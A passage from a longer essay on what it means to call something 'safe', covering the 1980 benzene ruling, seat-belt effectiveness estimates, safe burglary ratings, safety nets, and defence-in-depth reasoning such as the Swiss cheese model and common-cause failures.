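In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a safe workplace is one without risk. A 1970 law let the Secretary of Labor issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), acting for the Secretary, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, which is used in motor fuels and solvents, can cause leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no direct evidence that it does so at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone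 clearly proves one, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free". He observed that driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk, and OSHA had to find such a risk before it could regulate.

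Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal might well be. The risk from benzene fell between the two. According to industry testimony, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death per 90,000 workers a year, or a risk of about one in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. Even this industry estimate is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The Court found that OSHA had not done what the law required before changing the limit, not that 10 parts per million was safe.

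Congress had faced the same question when it wrote the law. An early draft called for standards to assure that no employee would suffer "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked what this would mean for workers bitten by mosquitoes in Florida, and Congress changed "any" to "material".

Only four of the nine justices joined the passage on the meaning of "safe". Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote, thought Congress had unlawfully left the choice of a standard to the Secretary. But Stevens and the dissenters agreed on Lowrance's main point. Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that facts alone cannot settle whether a risk is tolerable, and Stevens quoted the passage and agreed with it.

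### Reasonable certainty of no harm

By contrast, eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, the US federal rule on food additives, defines a substance as safe if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The rule adds that nobody can establish with complete certainty that any substance is absolutely harmless.

Neither standard demands perfection. A workplace that is safe in Stevens's sense may still harm a few workers, as long as the risk is not significant. The food rule allows scientists some uncertainty, but a safe additive isn't supposed to harm anyone at the amounts people are likely to eat. If tests proved that a sweetener kills one consumer in ten million, the risk might be insignificant by Stevens's standard. On a plain reading of the food rule, though, the sweetener would not be safe, because scientists would know it was harmful.

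The two standards also treat a lack of evidence differently. OSHA had to show that benzene at the old limit probably posed a significant risk, so a lack of evidence favoured the old limit. With an additive, a lack of evidence counts against safety, since scientists who know little about a substance can't be reasonably certain it is harmless. An engineer who puts "safe" in the name of a new property is more like the additive's maker, because she is asserting safety. She needs more support for that claim than the fact that nobody has yet reported a failure. ISO/IEC likewise warn that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk.

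### Who decides what is tolerable?

If "safe" means that the risk is tolerable, then whoever decides what is tolerable also decides what is safe. A government could make an unsafe factory safe just by raising the permitted risk. The ISO/IEC guide refers to the "current values of society", but society has no settled view about most products. The guide leaves the risk assessment either to the committee that writes a standard or to those who use the standard, such as manufacturers. It also counts cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine tolerable risk, so a manufacturer could judge its own product safe partly because improving it would be expensive.

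DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority* (2015), an essay by a safety specialist in the oil and gas industry, criticizes the usual definitions for leaving "unacceptable risk" vague. Some people set a clear limit and call any risk within it acceptable. Others keep reducing a risk until the next improvement costs more than it is worth. The essay's example of the first approach is an airline pilot, who completes a safety checklist and then takes off. Aircraft designers need the second approach, because they can always make an aircraft a little safer by giving up something else.

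In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) criticises the car industry's definition of safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". In his view, this means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to be recalled, and acceptable safety requires more. To illustrate, he asks his audience whether they would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible.

The objection is right that someone has to judge how much risk is tolerable, because measurement cannot settle that. How much this matters depends on who makes the judgement and whether they publish it. An aircraft manufacturer cannot meet the one-in-a-billion limit by deciding to tolerate more crashes, and anyone who thinks the limit is too lax can argue for a stricter one. But when a seller sets the tolerable level and keeps it private, the buyer learns little more from the word "safe" than that the seller accepts the risk.

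### Zero deaths as a goal

Some safety planners refuse to accept any level of serious harm. Sweden's parliament adopted such a policy for road traffic, Vision Zero, in 1997. According to *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023), the policy's central claim is that every severe crash is an avoidable failure and that the only satisfactory goal is zero deaths and serious injuries. About 1.3 million people a year die in road crashes worldwide, and the handbook says that people long regarded such deaths as a necessary consequence of mobility.

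Critics call the goal unrealistic. The editors reply that practical experience has shown "again and again" that the approach can reduce deaths and serious injuries if authorities apply it systematically. One of the editors, Claes Tingvall, played a decisive part in creating the policy, so they are not neutral. The effect of the goal is also hard to separate from that of safer cars and lower speed limits, which a country might have introduced anyway.

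Still, a goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. Planners may stop once they reach a tolerable level of risk, whereas under Vision Zero every death is a reason to look for another improvement. ISO/IEC leave some room for this thinking by describing tolerable risk as a balance between what is achievable and "the ideal of absolute safety".

Aiming for absolute safety doesn't entitle anyone to claim to have achieved it. A road authority can work towards zero deaths while reporting that two people died on one of its roads last year. If it takes Vision Zero seriously, it will be reluctant to call that road safe, even if every other road in the country had more deaths.

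## How well do safety belts, safes and safety nets work?

The defence of imperfect safety labels relies on the fact that belts, safes and nets can fail, but it leaves out how often and in what circumstances. A device that fails once in a million uses is a weak precedent for one that fails half the time. For safety belts, at least, the failure rate is surprisingly high.

### How a belt protects

When a car hits a wall, its front crumples and it stops, but a passenger without a belt keeps moving at the original speed until she hits the dashboard or the windscreen. Kidd, in *Seat belts*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calls this impact the second collision. A belt holds her to the seat, so she slows down with the car while its front crumples. It also keeps her inside the car and spreads the force over the shoulder, ribs and pelvis, which are strong.

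A body that moves at speed *v* and stops evenly over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/2*d*, so doubling the distance halves the force. Nave, in *Force on Driver in Example Car Crash*, applies this to a car travelling at about 30 miles per hour that stops within one foot. An unbelted driver hits the interior and stops in about a fifth of a foot, at 150 times the acceleration of gravity (150 g). With a belt that doesn't stretch, he stops in the same foot as the car, at about 30 g. If the belt stretches enough to give him another six inches, he stops at 20 g. For a 160-pound driver, the average force drops from 12 tons without a belt to 1.6 tons with the stretching belt.

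Engineers have since added pretensioners, which pull the slack out of the belt as soon as they sense a crash, and load limiters, which let some webbing out when the force on the belt gets too high. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, all new American cars and light trucks had both in the front seats by model year 2008, although no rule required them.

Official tests cover the belt itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 209; Seat belt assemblies* (2011) requires the lap part of a three-point belt to withstand at least 22,241 newtons, about the weight of 2.3 tonnes, and the shoulder part 17,793 newtons. Testers also rub the webbing, expose it to strong light and let micro-organisms grow on it, and it must keep most of its strength after each test. The buckle must open under a force of no more than 133 newtons, so that a person can get out, but stay shut when squeezed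 with 1,779 newtons.

The same standard defines a seat belt as a device to secure a person "in order to mitigate the results of any accident". A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), covers crash tests of whole vehicles with dummies inside. Its stated purpose is to reduce the number of deaths and the severity of injuries. Neither standard guarantees that the wearer will survive.

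### What a 45 per cent lower risk means

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) estimates that a lap and shoulder belt lowers the risk of death by 45 per cent for people in the front seats of cars and by 60 per cent for those in the front of light trucks, which include pickups, vans and SUVs. For moderate to critical injuries, the estimated reductions are 50 per cent in cars and 65 per cent in light trucks.

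If 100 front-seat car occupants had crashes that would kill them all unbelted, wearing belts would save 45 of them and 55 would still die. In light trucks, 40 would still die. So in car crashes that would kill an unbelted occupant, a belt fails more often than it succeeds. Most crashes are much milder, and an unbelted person would survive them too.

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 10,402 people who died in cars and light trucks that year while wearing a belt or sitting in a child seat. We can use that number to estimate roughly how many people belts saved. If *D* belted people die and belts prevent a fraction *e* of deaths, belts save about *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*) people. This gives about 8,500 people if *e* is 45 per cent, the figure for cars, and 15,600 if it is 60 per cent, the figure for light trucks. The true number is probably in between, since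 the dead were in both kinds of vehicle. NHTSA's own estimate for 2017, when slightly more belted people died, was 14,955.

The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Using data from fatal crashes between 1977 and 1985, *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases* (Kahane, 2018), a report for NHTSA, states that belts cut deaths by 34 per cent in side impacts, 43 per cent in frontal impacts and 75 per cent in crashes that began with the car rolling over. Rollovers throw people out of cars, and belts are very good at preventing that. Among people in fatal crashes in 2023, NHTSA found that 25 per cent of the unbelted were thrown completely out of the vehicle, against 1 per cent of the belted. Of all those thrown out, 82 per cent died. In a side impact, the door may crush the person sitting next to it, and a belt can do little to prevent that.

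### Why death rates alone mislead

It may seem easy to measure what belts do by comparing the death rates of people with and without them. In 2024, 91.2 per cent of people in front seats wore belts, but 48.4 per cent of the dead whose belt use was known had been unbelted. The unbelted were therefore 8.8 per cent of the people on the road and 48.4 per cent of the dead. Dividing each group's share of the deaths by its share of the people gives

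(48.4 ÷ 8.8) ÷ (51.6 ÷ 91.2) ≈ 9.7.

A 45 per cent reduction in the risk of death means that a person without a belt is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as likely to die as a person with one. Even a 60 per cent reduction makes the person only 2.5 times as likely to die, not almost ten times, as the calculation above implies.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different people. Observers count belts in front seats and in daylight, while the dead include people in back seats and people who crashed at night, when fewer wear belts. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives a better match. Among front-seat occupants who died in the daytime in 2024, 39.7 per cent were unbelted, which lowers the ratio from 9.7 to 6.8. (Belt use in 2025 was almost the same, at 91.3 per cent, but NHTSA will not have the matching deaths until early 2027.)

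Most of what remains is probably due to how unbelted people drive. In NHTSA's counts for 2024, about 37 per cent of the unbelted drivers in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit, compared with 17 per cent of the other drivers. About 32 per cent were speeding, compared with 13 per cent. Kidd adds that people who drive unbelted at night have more past traffic violations and criminal arrests. Such drivers have more crashes and worse ones, so they would die at a higher rate than other drivers even if they all wore belts.

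### Comparing two people in the same car

Researchers avoid this problem with double-pair comparison. They look only at cars with two people in the front, at least one of whom died, and use passenger deaths to measure how severe the crashes were. This accounts for reckless drivers having worse crashes, because their passengers are in them too.

Suppose *N* cars crash in a similar way, and each unbelted driver has a chance *d* of dying and each passenger a chance *p*. About *Nd* drivers and *Np* passengers die, so the ratio of driver to passenger deaths is *d*/*p*, whatever *N* is. If belted drivers have a chance *b* of dying, the ratio for them is *b*/*p*. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives *b*/*d*, the driver's risk with a belt as a fraction of the risk without one.

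Kahane works through the method with real deaths from 1977 to 1985, when few American states required belts.

| Who wore a belt | Drivers killed | Front passengers killed | Drivers per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Driver only | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Passenger only | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Both | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

When neither person wore a belt, drivers and passengers died in almost equal numbers. When only the driver wore one, about half as many drivers died as passengers. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk by 1 − 0.489/0.983, or 50.3 per cent. As a separate check, the two rows with belted passengers give 1 − 0.826/1.655, or 50.1 per cent. The same steps give about 41 per cent for passengers. There are about three drivers for every front passenger on the road, so Kahane's combined figure is 47.8 per cent, close to the official 45.

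It is reassuring that 50.3 and 50.1 agree so closely, but the numbers of belted people were small, and estimates for single years ranged from 28 to 55 per cent. Leonard Evans's earlier study, *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (1986), tested the method more widely by varying the age, seat and belt use of the second person, which produced 46 nearly independent estimates.

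The method assumes that the driver's belt doesn't affect the passenger. This isn't quite true, because an unbelted person can be thrown against others in the car. Kidd cites research in which this raised the others' risk of injury or death by 40 per cent. If unbelted drivers sometimes kill their passengers this way, the extra passenger deaths make those drivers' own risk look smaller by comparison, so the method slightly understates how much belts protect their wearers.

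A larger error works in the opposite direction. When most states made belts compulsory in the mid-1980s, the measured benefit jumped to about 62 per cent, although the belts had hardly changed. Kahane attributes the jump to unbelted survivors who told the police that they had worn belts. If 20 of 100 unbelted drivers die and 10 of 100 belted drivers die, belts halve the risk. But if a quarter of the 80 unbelted survivors claim that they wore belts, the records show 20 deaths among 80 unbelted drivers and 10 among 120 belted ones, so belts seem to cut the risk by 67 per cent rather than 50.

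Recorders built into newer cars support this explanation. In a sample of crashes from 2002, belt use was 94 per cent according to police reports but 60 per cent according to the recorders. The recorders can also be wrong, for instance when someone buckles the belt behind his back, but such a large difference is hard to explain without false claims of belt use. NHTSA therefore scales down its newer results to match those from before the laws.

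The official estimates thus rest largely on cars from the 1970s and 1980s. In 2018, Kahane could match recorder data to only 411 vehicles in fatal crashes and thought that a new estimate would need about ten times as many. NHTSA still gave the 45 per cent figure in May 2026. Today's belts may do better, but they are unlikely to save nearly everyone, given how many belted people still die.

In many of those deaths, the belt may have done everything its standard requires, with the webbing intact and the buckle shut, while the crash crushed the space around the passenger or stopped her too abruptly. A belt can also injure the person it holds, which is one reason for load limiters, and it protects less well if the lap part lies across the belly instead of the hips.

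### The locks of 1851

A safe has to withstand people who want to open it and can study its design first. In 1851, London's best locks were supposed to be impossible to pick. For decades Bramah had displayed one in its Piccadilly window, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Its rival Chubb sold a lock that jammed if a picker lifted one of its levers too high, so the owner would notice the attempt.

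Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London that year to promote an American lock at the Great Exhibition. In July, in front of witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on the door of a Westminster strongroom in about 25 minutes. The jamming mechanism helped him, because each jam showed that he had lifted a lever too far. He then took up Bramah's offer and opened the Bramah lock after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

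Bramah's firm complained that Hobbs had been able to fix his apparatus in place and work undisturbed, which no burglar could do. The arbitrators awarded him the 200 guineas anyway, and they were right under the terms of the offer, which promised the money to anyone who could open the lock and set no time limit. But a shopkeeper with a Bramah lock had little reason to replace it, because a thief who needed 51 hours would usually be caught, and most thieves were much less skilled than Hobbs.

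Safe makers kept advertising "burglar-proof" safes through the 19th century, while burglars adopted better drills and nitroglycerine and, in the early 20th century, cutting torches. The American testing organisation UL now titles its standard for these products *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687). The word "resistant" implies that the protection has limits, as it does in ISO/IEC's change from "non-slip" to "slip resistant" floors.

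### Fifteen minutes of drilling

A UL rating states how long a safe resists a given set of tools. These are some of the main classes.

| Rating | Net working time | Tools that the testers may use |
|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Hand tools, lock picks, portable electric drills, grinding points and devices that apply pressure |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, with abrasive cutting wheels and power saws |
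| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, with gas cutting torches |
| TXTL-60 | 60 minutes | The same, with explosives |

The testers know how the safe is built. For a TL-15 rating, they attack the door and the front, and the safe fails if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through it. Burglars may prefer to attack the back or the floor, so some ratings end in "x6", meaning all six sides passed.

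"Net working time" includes only the minutes when someone is working on the safe. The clock stops while the testers change a drill bit, rest or discuss what to try next. A real burglar also has to find the weak points himself and keep listening for the police, so a TL-15 safe may keep him busy for an hour or more. But it may last less than 15 minutes against tools that the test did not include, such as cutting torches.

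The European standard EN 1143-1 combines time and tools in one score. Testers multiply the minutes they spend with a tool by a coefficient for that tool, and add a fixed value for having brought it:

score = (minutes × coefficient) + fixed value.

More powerful tools have higher coefficients. Suppose a saw had a coefficient of 5 and a fixed value of 20 (both figures are invented). Twelve minutes of sawing would then score 80, and 20 minutes would score 120. A grade III safe must score at least 80 before the testers have made a hole big enough to reach through, and at least 120 before they have full access. For grade I, the minimums are 30 and 50. The testers look for the quickest way in, as a burglar would, and the lowest score decides the grade.

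Insurers use the grades to decide how much they will cover. In Britain, they commonly insure up to £10,000 in cash in a grade I safe and £35,000 in a grade III one. These limits are a practical form of tolerable risk, since a stronger safe is worth buying only if its contents would justify a longer, harder attack.

Measuring how well safes work outside the laboratory is harder than for belts. Burglars choose their targets, so they may avoid a safe because they can see that it is strong, or a strong safe may attract better burglars who guess that it holds more. Comparing break-ins at owners of strong and weak safes would mix these effects, and a burglary has no second safe to serve as a comparison, as a passenger in the same car does for belts.

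Some failures also bypass the tested parts. A thief may find the combination on a note in a drawer, threaten the owner, or carry off a small safe and open it elsewhere. Over the Easter holiday weekend in 2015, thieves in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district, drilled through the thick concrete wall of a vault instead of going through its heavy door. An alarm went off on the first night, but the police did not respond and a guard who came saw no damage from outside and left, so the thieves had the rest of the weekend to finish.

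The wall in Hatton Garden delayed the thieves, who had to come back on a second night with new equipment, but nobody used that time to stop them. A safe that resists for 30 minutes protects its contents if the police arrive within 20, but over an unwatched weekend it only makes the burglary take longer.

### Nets on building sites

A safety net, like a safety belt, protects people by giving them a longer distance in which to stop. Someone who falls 30 feet reaches about 30 miles per hour, the speed of the car in Nave's example. On concrete she would stop within inches. If a net sags five feet while catching her, her average deceleration is about 6 g (the 30-foot fall divided by the five-foot stopping distance), which people can usually survive.

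OSHA, the agency in the benzene case, requires nets on US construction sites to hang as close as practicable below the place where people work, and never more than 30 feet below it. The net must also extend outwards, by a distance that grows with the drop, because a person who walks off an edge keeps moving forwards as she falls. At a brisk walk, she would land about two metres out after falling 30 feet.

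| Drop from the working surface to the net | How far the net must extend beyond the edge |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 feet | 8 feet |
| More than 5 and up to 10 feet | 10 feet |
| More than 10 feet | 13 feet |

Before anyone relies on the net, the employer must test it by dropping a 400-pound bag of sand into it from at least 42 inches above the highest surface where people work. If the net is 30 feet below that surface, the bag lands with more than twice the energy of a 200-pound worker who falls from the surface. The employer must repeat the test whenever the net is moved or has had a major repair, and every six months if it stays in place. If a drop test would be unreasonable, a competent person may certify the net instead.

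Unlike the tests for belts and safes, which use samples, this test is normally done on the net that will catch people, in the place where it hangs, so it can reveal a badly tied rope or a beam too close underneath. But a net can deteriorate after a test, so OSHA also requires weekly inspections. Workers have to clear out fallen tools and scrap before the next shift, since a person who lands on a dropped wrench may be badly hurt even if the net holds.

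### The two nets of the Golden Gate Bridge

A famous safety net hung under the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco while workers built the deck in 1936 and 1937. Joseph Strauss, the chief engineer, had the rope net extend about ten feet beyond the bridge on each side. It saved 19 men, who called themselves the Halfway to Hell Club.

On 17 February 1937, a work platform weighing several tons broke loose with a crew on it, fell into the net and tore it away from the bridge. Twelve men fell more than 200 feet into the water, and ten of them died. Until that day, only one worker had died on the project.

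The net caught the 19 men who fell by themselves, but it gave way when a platform many times heavier than a man came down with the other 12. Its overall failure rate, more than a third of the men who fell into it, is therefore a poor guide to whether it would have caught the next man to slip. Builders at the time expected about one death for every million dollars that a bridge cost, or some 35 deaths for this one, and 11 men died. The net accounts for part of the difference, but Strauss also enforced other precautions, such as hard hats.

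In January 2024 the authorities finished a second net on the bridge, this one to prevent suicides, which had occurred there since the bridge opened. The steel net runs along both sides, hangs about 20 feet below the walkway and extends about 20 feet outwards.

Before the work began, about 30 people a year died by suicide at the bridge. In 2024, the first full year with the net, eight still did, roughly 73 per cent fewer. One year is a short time, but a yearly count that averages 30 normally varies by only five or six by chance, so a drop to eight is very unlikely to be luck.

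Unlike a builder's net, this net is also meant to discourage people from jumping, so the authorities say publicly that landing on its steel mesh hurts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from people it never has to catch. A drop test could show whether the net would hold a person, but only the yearly count of deaths can measure deterrence.

In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the bridge in earlier decades. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the common objection that people who are stopped will nearly always end their lives later or somewhere else. The result may not apply fully to nets, because the people in the study had contact with the police and often with doctors, which a net alone does not provide.

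### Three different promises

A safety belt is meant to reduce harm in a crash, a safe to delay an attacker, and a builder's net to catch falls within a certain load and area. The defenders' argument treats the three alike because each can fail to prevent harm. But a device can do everything its makers and testers said it would and still fail to prevent harm.

The 45 per cent estimate already allows for some belted drivers dying, and a burglar who opens a TL-15 safe after an hour of drilling does not disprove its rating. But if a net that had just passed its drop test tore under a single worker, something would have gone wrong with the net or the test. The net therefore comes closest of the three to a guarantee. The platform of 1937 exceeded any load a net could reasonably have been expected to hold.

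Claims about belts, safes and nets could also go out of date for different reasons. Drivers might change how they drive when they feel protected by a belt. Burglars, unlike car crashes, adapt to the protection, so an impressive safe rating may mean little once a new cutting tool comes on the market. A claim about a net stays true as long as the ropes are sound and nobody puts more weight above it than it can hold.

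Buyers learn this information from crash estimates, the rating plate on the safe or the record of the drop test, not from the names. So when an engineer defends a new safety label by pointing to safety belts, it is fair to ask which harm the new property reduces, by how much, and under what conditions. Researchers have spent 40 years answering those questions for belts.

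## When do imperfect layers add up to enough protection?

A safety belt saves fewer than half of the car occupants who would die without one, but the car also has brakes and a front that crumples. If the driver is still badly hurt, an ambulance crew may save her. Engineers call this defence in depth. They put several layers between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that when one fails, another may still work.

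*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes the layers of protection in a nuclear power station. Cladding around the fuel contains the radiation. If the cladding doesn't hold, a shutdown system stops the reaction, and if that fails too, there is still a containment building around the whole reactor.

Excusing a device's failures because it is only one layer of protection means relying on the other layers. How often the device can acceptably fail then depends on how often the other layers work when it fails.

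### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces its history. Reason became interested in human error in the early 1970s, after he put cat food in the teapot while his cat was howling to be fed. In 1987 he and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched an accident model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

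*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the Swiss cheese model of accidents to doctors. Each layer of defence is a slice, and each weakness in it is a hole. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose of a drug. A pharmacist should catch the error, or failing that a nurse, or failing that an alarm on the pump that delivers the drug. If the pharmacist misreads the prescription, Reason would call this an active failure, which opens a hole in that layer only briefly. But the hospital may have bought pumps whose alarms go off so often that nurses ignore them. Reason calls this a latent condition. It can go unnoticed for years, but managers can find and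 fix it before anyone gets hurt.

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) supports this emphasis with an industry analysis of 180 incidents at nuclear plants. The analysts identified 387 root causes, of which only about 8 per cent began with the operators. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers.

Reason's model explains how a system can run for years without an accident even though every layer has weaknesses. It doesn't specify how many layers are enough, and Reason admitted that no experiment could refute it.

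### Multiplying the failures

Suppose each of the hospital's three checks misses one wrong dose in ten. Out of 1,000 wrong doses, the pharmacist misses 100, the nurse misses ten of those, and the alarm misses one of the ten. So all three layers fail together one time in 1,000, although each is rather poor.

In general, if F₁, F₂ and F₃ stand for the failures of the three layers,

P(all fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₁ and F₂).

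Layers are independent if the failure of some doesn't change the chance that another fails. The formula then becomes the product rule, which multiplies the separate failure rates: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The nurse, however, sees only the errors that the pharmacist missed, and these are probably harder to spot than most. If a drug comes in two strengths with almost identical labels, the pharmacist and the nurse may both overlook the same mistake. Suppose the nurse misses half of the 100 errors that the pharmacist missed, and the alarm misses half of the remaining 50. Then 25 patients get the wrong dose instead of one. This can happen even if each check, tested separately on ordinary errors, misses only one in ten.

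Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, points out that the very low accident probabilities calculated for nuclear plants depend on the assumption that barriers fail independently. Engineers justify this assumption by using barriers that work on different physical principles. She argues that this justification no longer holds when software replaces the physical devices.

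### Two valves that stick for the same reason

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Suppose a steam boiler has two identical safety valves, each of which sticks shut one time in 100. If they fail independently, both stick one time in 10,000. But both valves are exposed to the same steam, and scale from hard water could jam both at once.

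Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group. If *Q* is the chance that one valve fails and *β* is the shared fraction of its failures, then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − *β*)*Q*)² + *βQ*.

The squared term covers the valves that happen to fail separately at the same time, and the other term covers the shared failures. With *Q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the result is

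0.009² + 0.001 = 0.000081 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

This is about eleven times the figure for independent valves, although only a tenth of the failures are shared. Adding more valves of the same kind hardly helps.

| Number of identical valves | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
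| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The model exaggerates by assuming that a shared cause always disables every valve. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes more detailed models in its handbook for risk analysts. One of them includes the chance that a cause which has disabled two components also disables a third. If that chance is a half, the probability that all three valves fail is about 0.0005, so the third valve does add some protection.

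The shared fraction comes from what the components have in common. The standard that the NRC cites names four such factors: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Analysts estimate the fraction from records of past failures. If 90 recorded events disabled one valve of a pair and 10 disabled both, the estimate is a tenth. For equipment without such records, engineers can make a rougher estimate of *β* using a checklist about design and operation in IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels.

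Buying from two manufacturers may not help much because, as the NRC warns, their designs may be the same. Even different designs can share a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed both in pumps driven by electric motors and in pumps driven by turbines. The problem can be worse with software, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs, and both will fail if they receive an input that triggers a bug.

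### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson imagines a ship that an analyst has calculated to be practically unsinkable. It should still carry lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. The example is based on the Titanic, which had lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed that its watertight compartments made it unsinkable. About 1,500 people died. Hansson concludes that improving an early barrier does not justify cutting back a later one.

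Lifeboats are a good second layer because they don't depend on why the hull failed. Passengers can use them whether the ship hit an iceberg or a welder made a mistake that nobody anticipated. A second hull of the same design would be much less useful.

Sweden's plan for nuclear waste follows similar reasoning. Engineers would seal the waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with bentonite clay and bury it deep in rock chosen because little would leak through it to the surface. Hansson says the usual standards of risk analysis wouldn't require all of these barriers. But if the copper fails for some unknown reason, the clay may still hold the waste. He adds that the extra barriers may also be meant to calm public opposition, though he doubts they always do.

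Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the underlying worry into a formula. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

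Suppose engineers calculate that three layers will all fail one time in a million. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that they have wrongly assumed independence, and that in this case the layers all fail one time in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.98 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.02 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 48,000, which is 21 times the engineers' figure. A fourth layer would change this very little unless it also worked in the cases where the engineers are mistaken.

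Nobody knows these inputs exactly, but Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that flawed arguments are common. A statistical model of retractions in biomedicine suggests that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

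They also discuss a real safety case, for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

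After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the physicists' safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and calculated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a roughly correct conclusion, so the formula must include both the probability of a flaw and the probability of disaster *given* a flaw.

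Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an estimate can lower the risk as well as raise it. But if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even though it may be flawed too. A safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and matter would already have trapped similar ones produced by cosmic rays. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

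Arguments can also have common causes of failure. The first two rest on theories about how black holes behave, so a mistake about black holes might undermine both. The last one still needs theory, but it also uses observations of old stars, so it is probably the most valuable addition.

### Can extra layers make an accident more likely?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful about adding safeguards. He argues in *Normal Accidents* that they make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for instance, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

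*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) repeats another of Perrow's examples. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for operators to step in.

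Layers can also hide faults. If one of the boiler's valves sticks and the other opens, the pressure falls and the owner may not notice that only one valve still works. In 1990, Reason warned that elaborate defences in depth make a system "opaque to those who control it".

Suppose a boiler's valve sticks once in 50 years on average and stays stuck until someone tests it. It is stuck about 1 per cent of the time if it is tested every year, and about 9 per cent if it is tested every ten years. An engineer who assumes that each layer fails 1 per cent of the time and multiplies those rates will badly underestimate the risk from a boiler that nobody tests.

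Perrow also worried that extra layers encourage people to take risks. A boiler owner who trusts his second valve may stop repairing the pressure control. If the valve is independent and fails one time in 100, it still makes him safer unless his carelessness makes dangerous pressures 100 times as frequent. But if the valve fails half the time, doubling the frequency of dangerous pressures cancels its benefit.

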